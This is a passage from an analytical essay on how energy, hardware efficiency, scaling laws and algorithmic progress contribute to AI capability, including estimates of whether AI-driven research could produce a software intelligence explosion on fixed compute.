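The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem in 2000 to what he called the ultimate laptop, one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. A real one-kilogram laptop contains the same energy but can't compute with it, because nearly all of it is in the mass of its atoms. Lloyd was calculating what physical law permits and had no design for such a machine. To use all of its energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its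 matter into radiation and particles at about 600 million degrees.

Even this machine would make errors, and the heat from erasing them could leave only through its surface. A one-litre cube at that temperature radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly as much as the Sun. Dividing that power by kT ln 2 at the laptop's own temperature gives about 7 × 10⁴⁰ erasures a second, enough to correct one error in every seven or eight billion steps. If errors were more frequent than that, the machine would have to slow down.

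### Learning per joule

Operations per joule measure how efficiently a machine computes, but not how much it learns. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures that come closer to measuring learning. The first is the number of new bits about its environment's structure that a system stores per joule it uses. The second is the number of bits of control a system has per joule needed to act. A system that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

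Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on learning of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, the same as Landauer's. The limit holds only if the system reuses its memory. A machine that received an endless supply of blank memory from outside could copy information into it reversibly and use almost no energy of its own, but a fair comparison has to include the energy used to blank that memory.

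Their worked example shows how much the result depends on such choices. They compare two small language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger model predicts test text better, by 0.45 bits per token, and took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more to train. Over a billion tokens, the gain is about 0.1 bits per extra joule. Over ten billion tokens, it would be 1 bit per extra joule with the same two models.

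So the 0.1 doesn't mean that language models learn 3.5 × 10²¹ times less efficiently than physics allows. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the numbers depend on the benchmark and are not a universal score for intelligence. Researchers can use them to compare how much two training methods learn per joule, if both use the same test and count the same energy, but not to rank a language model against a robot or judge whether what a system learned is useful.

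### How much room is left

The steps from a real training run to Landauer's limit look like this for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Level | FLOP/J | Gain over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| H100s training Llama 3.1, at the meter | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | |
| H100 at its peak, chip alone | 1.4 × 10¹² | about 7 |
| Estimated ceiling for ordinary silicon | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 207 |
| Landauer's limit with the same circuits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | about 250 |
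| Reversible logic | no known limit | |

Going from the first level to the silicon ceiling would increase computation per joule by a factor of about 1,500, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. The obstacles are engineering problems, namely idle chips, cooling, long wires and high voltages. Rubin chips doing low-precision work already achieve part of this gain. The next 2.4 orders of magnitude are limited partly by physics, because thermal noise forces any ordinary chip to use more than the minimum energy on each bit. Landauer's limit is a physical limit, but it applies only to machines that erase information. Beyond it, the obstacles are errors, speed and the cost of slow chips, and nobody knows how far engineers can get.

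The silicon ceiling matters most for the next few decades. If their energy efficiency improved 40% a year, chips would take about 22 years to gain the factor of 1,500. Training runs would grow by the same factor in less than six years if they kept growing 3.5-fold a year, as in Sharma's fit.

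## How much capability comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms

Using more electricity for training is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. The best evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which relate the computation used in training to how well a model predicts text. To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes by the same method and measure each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

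The best-known scaling law comes from the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more computation can remove.

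Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation C can have more parameters only by using fewer tokens. At the best balance, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the reducible loss falls in proportion to

> C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original exponents (α = 0.339 and β = 0.285), that power is −0.155, so halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times as much computation. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the fit by reading the data for 240 runs off the colours of the points in a published chart. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a power of −0.178 and a factor of about 49. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Because of the same mistake, the formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla.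 The corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes as models grow because the corrected α and β are nearly equal.

The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and then halves the reducible loss twice. It converts operations to electricity at 10¹² FLOP/J. The last column shows the typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean, e^−L).

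| Training computation | Electricity | Reducible loss | Total loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 0.16 GWh | 0.157 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 GWh | 0.078 | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 390 GWh | 0.039 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| Unlimited | | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

The lower rows are extrapolations far beyond the models in the fit. If they are roughly right, the energy view is correct that more electricity keeps lowering the loss when hardware efficiency and methods stay the same. But each doubling of computation removes only about 12% of the remaining reducible loss, so the second halving takes 49 times as much energy as the first and lowers the loss by half as much.

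### From loss to capability

A rise from 13.9% to 15.0% may be more important than it sounds, because the loss is an average over every token, and many tokens have little to do with what people want from a model. A model that learned to multiply large numbers would have a new ability, but its average loss on web pages would barely change, because few sentences contain a multiplication.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark scores from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models reach for a given amount of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This limit rises with the logarithm of computation and then flattens out. On four of the six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones: the share of later models that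 scored below the limit differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the limit. Newer methods therefore seem to have raised the limit little on most of these tests, but a good deal in mathematics.

A benchmark can't measure progress among models that all score close to 0% or 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

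> score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. When developers train models of several sizes with the same method, capability rises by about 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Ten times the computation therefore adds about 0.39 units, and a hundred times adds about 0.77.

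On this scale, as with the loss, each equal gain requires multiplying the energy by the same factor. But the scale's units are arbitrary, and the returns look larger on other measures. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found that a model's capability predicts fairly well the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Together, their two fits imply that doubling the training computation makes the longest manageable task about 1.5 times as long, and that ten times the computation makes it about four times as long. People who disagree about whether returns to computation are collapsing or holding up may be using different measures of the same models.

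### More computation per answer

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it responds, and its accuracy on hard problems usually rises with the number of tokens it writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a source of improvement separate from larger training runs. The returns diminish in the same way as they do for training, because each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by roughly the same factor.

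Unlike training, reasoning uses energy again for every answer. Suppose reasoning lets a developer cut nine-tenths of a 140-gigawatt-hour training run but makes each answer ten times as long, raising the energy per answer from Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours to 6. The developer saves 126 gigawatt-hours in training but uses 5.4 watt-hours more per answer, so the extra energy cancels the saving after about 23 billion answers, or 23 for each of a billion users.

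### How fast algorithms improve

How fast algorithmic efficiency seems to improve depends on the target researchers choose. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms seem less important, because older models could have reached it with a little more computation. With a very hard target, an older model might have needed an impossible amount of computation, and nearly all the progress would seem to come from algorithms.

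The most quoted estimate for language models is that algorithmic efficiency multiplies by about 3 each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The calculation assumes, wrongly, that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If those with the most computation also tend to have the best methods, it can't reliably separate the effect of computation from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, in which case efficiency would multiply by about 1.1 each year.

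Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to separate the two by using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation. That is where the figure of 0.168 comes from. They then looked at the best models from all developers and found that capability was rising by 0.297 units a year more than the growth in computation could explain. Dividing by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives

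> e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so a given capability took about a sixth as much training computation each year. But the answer depends heavily on the family. The first two Llama generations give 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. With the statistical error included, the range runs from 1 to 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the same researchers later guessed that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. But he noted that at that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and that this is hard to believe given how similar the two designs are.

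### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest of the well-known estimates of algorithmic progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he measured how fast the least training computation any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each result was about 60-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

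The individual results vary widely. The minimum training computation needed to reach one score fell by a factor of 2 a year, based on two models, while for another score it fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used a lot of computation to make up for mediocre methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to a factor of 44 a year and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other problems remain. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and some later models reason at length, so part of the computation has moved from training to answering.

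Scher measured how quickly others can match an existing capability with little computation, which is easier than reaching a new one. Once a strong model exists, others can distil it into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the original model's own training. Competitors also learn from the first success that the goal is possible, and often something about how to reach it.

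*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that computation at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the methods developers share became only 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods account for about 19% of the combined growth. Private methods matter too, since some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Even if a leading developer had gained that whole 61-fold advantage over the same period, shared and private methods together would account for about 42%. Technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it greatly reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities.

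Only progress at the frontier bears on whether more energy brings more intelligence. If catching up became 60 times more efficient each year, matching last year's best model would soon take very little electricity, which would greatly affect who can have one. But the best developer wouldn't necessarily be able to make next year's model with a sixtieth of the power.

### Methods that need scale

The usual estimates treat an efficient method as a fixed multiplier that helps small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training models with and without particular improvements. They were trying to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that earlier research had found between 2012 and 2023.

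Small-scale experiments accounted for far less than the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Most of the improvements tested saved less than half the computation. Together, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Including estimates from other research for data, mixtures of experts and the way models divide text into tokens, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

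They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models, at increasing scale. The transformer's advantage grew with the computation. It was about 8 times at the weaker of two levels of performance they compared and 29 times at the stronger, and extrapolating gives 77 times at the scale of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the total comes to

> 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

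Replacing LSTMs with early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have given in a decade.

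This makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and computation. The transformer was a new idea, but most of its advantage appeared only because developers then built much larger models. If the bakery's new method had worked twice as well with four ovens as with two, part of its gain would have depended on buying the extra ovens. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold gain is about 37% of a 3,360-fold gain. By these figures, roughly a third of the algorithmic progress would have been available to someone who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the rest also required greater scale.

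The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a transformer with a mixture of experts appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM as developers train it with more computation, even if no one invents anything new. The same series of models shows no progress relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient.

The evidence for all this is thin. The LSTMs had at most about 20 million parameters, and the result for 2023 depends on extending a trend across roughly five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes. A small error in the slope would change the figure of 352 a lot. A 6.5-fold gap also remains between the total and the 22,000 the researchers set out to explain.

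### Better data

Better training data may explain part of that gap. Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any reduction in the computation needed for training, so removing spam from the training text can count as a better algorithm. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain comes from better data, although he sees signs that new designs and training methods have recently begun to contribute more.

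In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while replacing the 2019 model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The early text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The late text came from a crawl of the whole web, which a program had filtered for pages that improve models.

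Changing both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. The runs were tiny, and the tests were fairly easy. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect.

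Better data supports the expectation that capability can grow without more power stations, since filtering text takes far less electricity than training a model 12 times as large. But the supply of web text is limited. Once developers have filtered it, they need new text from people or from other models, and generating text with models also uses electricity.

### Dividing the credit

Each year, the power needed for frontier training has doubled and hardware efficiency has risen by about 40%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year (2 × 1.4 × 3). Taking logarithms, as in the bakery example, power accounts for 33% of that growth (ln 2 ÷ ln 8.4), hardware for 16% and algorithms for 52%. Logarithms suit this case because capability on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the same percentages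 apply to the capability gained.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Taken from | Power | Hardware | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small scale | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 33% | 16% | 52% |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 25% | 12% | 64% |
| 10 | Epoch AI's guess | 21% | 10% | 69% |

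Figures from Ho, Denain and colleagues allow a rough check of the fourth row. They found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, and estimated that algorithms accounted for 0.297 of those units, or 54%. That leaves 0.253 units for computation. If each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation adds 0.168 units, computation must have grown about 4.5-fold a year.

Training computation has grown faster than the 2.8-fold a year that power and hardware together account for. Sharma estimates 3.5-fold a year, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) about 4-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about 5-fold for the largest models. The difference presumably comes from longer training runs, lower-precision arithmetic and chips that spend less time idle. If computation grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the shares are 26% for power, 12% for hardware, 41%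 for algorithms and 21% for these other changes.

A run that lasts twice as long at the same power uses twice the energy, whereas rounding numbers more coarsely saves energy. Energy's share therefore depends on how much of the difference came from longer runs. It would be 47% if they made up all of it and 26% if they made up none. On the central estimates, then, energy accounts for between a quarter and a half of the improvement at the frontier, which is substantial but not enough to say that intelligence simply follows the electricity supply. Energy's true share may be higher, because the calculation attributes gains that appear only at scale entirely to algorithms and ignores computation at inference.

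### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which had come out about six months earlier. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

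The explanation is that, from late 2024, developers found ways to make much more use of post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to follow instructions and work through problems. Until then, most language models had used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matched what had previously cost $200 million in pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, the product of a big pre-training run, was widely seen as disappointing.

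On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation adds 0.168 to the score, closing that gap with computation alone would have taken about 28 times as much, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. One of them, o3, scores 2.51, which is 0.91 higher than GPT-4. Tripling the computation explains at most 0.18 of that difference, or about 20%.

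Better algorithms account for only part of the remaining 80%. Unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the versions of o3 and GPT-5 behind these scores reason at length before answering, so some of the computation and electricity saved in training is used each time someone asks a question. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5.

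A developer can therefore make a large advance without a larger training run, which counts against the strong form of the energy view. It's less clear how often this can happen. Expanding post-training took little extra computation because it had been so small. Epoch AI calculated that once post-training made up a large part of total training computation, tripling it would nearly triple the total, and expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-4.5.

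### Price and energy

Few companies publish the electricity used per answer, but all of them publish prices, so researchers often use capability per dollar to track efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Gundlach and other researchers tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on three benchmarks. Cheaper hardware lowered the price about 1.3-fold a year. Better algorithms lowered it about another 3-fold a year (3.2-fold for graduate-level science questions), though the rate varied a lot with the score. The algorithmic figure is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so a change in one company's profit margin distorts the price less.

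*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement between the rate of 3 times a year and the estimates from training is misleading, because the figures measure different things. The price of an answer depends on the computation needed to run a model, and developers have lowered it mostly by distilling large models into small ones. Distillation helps small models catch up with capabilities that larger models already have, so the lower price is weak evidence of how much computation it will take to reach next year's capabilities.

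Price is an even poorer guide to energy use. If the whole 3.2-fold gain came from doing fewer operations, and chips performed 40% more operations per joule each year, the energy needed for a given answer would fall about 4.5-fold a year and the price 4.2-fold. These figures are close only because chips happen to have become cheaper about as fast as they became more efficient. At 2023 prices, an H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. Halving the chip's price would therefore cut the combined cost by 45% without saving any energy, while halving its electricity use would cut the cost by less than 5%.

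## Whether algorithms can keep improving without more computing power

If researchers can find better algorithms only through large experiments, a shortage of electricity slows AI progress even where algorithms supply most of the gains. Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work, so they need computing power to test them, including the ones that fail. DeepSeek, for example, had to train two large models to test multi-token prediction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

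Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods show their advantage only in large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is one example. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that limits on computing power, including energy shortages, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". People who expect a software intelligence explosion reply that enough good researchers, human or artificial, could make up for the experiments that can't be run.

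### Replacing computing power with researchers

Economists describe this trade-off by the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farm that can weed by hand or by machine has a high one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies the economists' standard formula to AI research:

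> pace of progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, and the coefficients of ½ give them equal weight. The exponent ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If C and L both start at 1, the pace of progress also starts at 1.

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/L). With computing power fixed at 1, ten times the labour gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8 times the pace. A thousand times the labour gives 1.998, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. For any elasticity σ below 1, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

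| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.83, algorithms could improve up to 32 times as fast as now, but this pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find. Doubling the computing power would double this ceiling on speed, so if the elasticity is below 1, a company with plenty of AI researchers would depend more and more on its supply of chips and electricity.

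An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling but still weakens the feedback loop. If labour and computing power have equal weight, four times the labour only doubles the pace. In the earlier example, where the returns to software research (*r*) were 2, each doubling of efficiency took 71% as long as the one before. With equal weights, each doubling takes as long as the last, and *r* must be above 2 for progress to speed up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions and find that with an elasticity below 1, software could explode on fixed computers only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could set off the explosion by itself. They think this is fairly implausible.

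### What four AI companies bought

Most estimates of the elasticity come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's staff, wages and computing power and of the price of renting GPUs.

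The method relies on changes in price. Over that decade, an operation on a chip became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time. If computing power easily replaces researchers, companies should have bought far more of it per employee, and they did. Each 1% fall in the relative price of computing came with about 2.6% more computing per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. If that figure is right, a limited supply of computing power does not put a ceiling on algorithmic progress.

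Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of operations, because a company that builds larger models may need larger experiments to improve them. The largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so experiments near that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as would be expected if researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

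The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether we measure computing in operations or in experiments. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest model grows to need a hundred times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. A company that moves money from salaries to computing is switching to the input that got cheaper if we count operations, but paying more and more for something it can't do without if we count experiments.

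The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across all companies and years, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. The estimate based on operations changed when they included the size of training runs in the calculation, which shouldn't have happened if it were correctly specified. It also fell to 0.89, low enough to imply a ceiling, when they calculated computing prices differently, though with equal weights that ceiling would be about 300-fold.

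### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure gives absurd results for AI. At an elasticity of 0.7, a limitless supply of superhuman researchers using today's computers could improve algorithms only about five times as fast as the present staff do. He finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30. Such researchers could test ideas on smaller models and predict how they would work at full size. They could also design better experiments, abandon unpromising ones early, and rewrite code at every level so that chips spend less time idle. He compares this with a washing-machine factory, which has much less to gain from optimising every step and no clear equivalent of a smaller experiment.

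The manufacturing studies also typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers might also be smarter and faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one, and the median answer was six times. Economists also find elasticities closer to 1 over longer periods, possibly because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

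His argument that bears most directly on energy is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments can grow even if computing power is fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* questions this, because progress elsewhere in software may not much reduce the computation that experiments need. In that case, a model driven by research labour alone overstates the chance of an explosion. Whitfill and Wu's experiments version has a similar implication. A better algorithm improves the largest training run as much as it improves the experiments, so the number of experiments a company can run near that size stays the same.

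Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has already shrunk. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the view that progress requires a constant number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen on fixed computers, because over those same years researchers could run ever larger experiments in absolute terms, and developers could use methods that work only at scale. Neither would continue without new computers.

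*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) assumed an elasticity of 1. Davidson now thinks that is probably a little high and puts the most likely range between 0.83 and 1. The exact figure may not matter at first. As the table shows, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast at the low end of his range and 3.2 times at the high end, but a million times the labour makes it 24 times as fast at the low end and 1,000 times at the high end. Davidson, one of the best-known proponents of the idea of a software intelligence explosion, gives a 10% to 40% chance of one in which effective compute for training rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

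### Better algorithms for the same computers

Even perfect researchers might discover methods that existing computers are too small to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

> capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. If AI worked this way, a burst of software research would have little effect until new data centres opened.

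The real relationship is probably less extreme, and its direction may partly reflect which methods companies looked for. They expected to have more computing power each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs, and may therefore have found mostly methods that work best in large ones. Researchers with a fixed supply of computers would look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories to some extent do now. Cunningham and colleagues think such a change in research direction may still allow rapid improvement on fixed computers, but nobody knows how many of these methods there are to find.

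### AI-driven research in 2026

AI systems already do some of this research, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from Anthropic, whose researchers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. The code each engineer added to Anthropic's software per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. None of these figures measures how fast algorithms improve, since an engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

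To judge whether this feedback could sustain itself, they multiply three quantities:

> return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms

Progress speeds up even with no growth in human staff or computing power if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research, the capability gained from more effective compute, and the research productivity gained from more capability. The calculation uses 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Each extra point must therefore make research more than about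 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger, since the rate for the latest models may be higher than the average over all 16 points.

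The inputs are rough, and some possible errors would mean the threshold is further away than estimated. The figure of 6.5 comes from a comparison across models, so it may include gains that came from better methods rather than more computation. Research resources may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Those models run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company can't expand AI labour without limit while its computing power stays fixed.

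An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests that chips are not the only constraint. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, in which they lacked good ideas and more electricity would have helped little.

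Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. If two steps of training each use half the computation and AI eliminates the computation for one, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts of progress like this, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster.

### When software outruns the machines

A self-sustaining loop of software improvement would still need machines to run the software it produced. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models software improvement and hardware separately. For software, the paper compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. In the simplest version of the model,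 more computing power speeds up all research without changing this ratio, so rapid progress is not in itself a sign that AI has begun to amplify its own improvement.

Infrastructure limits which AI systems people can run. In Burtsev's illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, available computing power grows by about 28% a year, and software takes about 12 years to advance from human-level AI to superintelligence.

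- If the world has eight times the computing power it needs when the software reaches human level, the machines stay ahead throughout.
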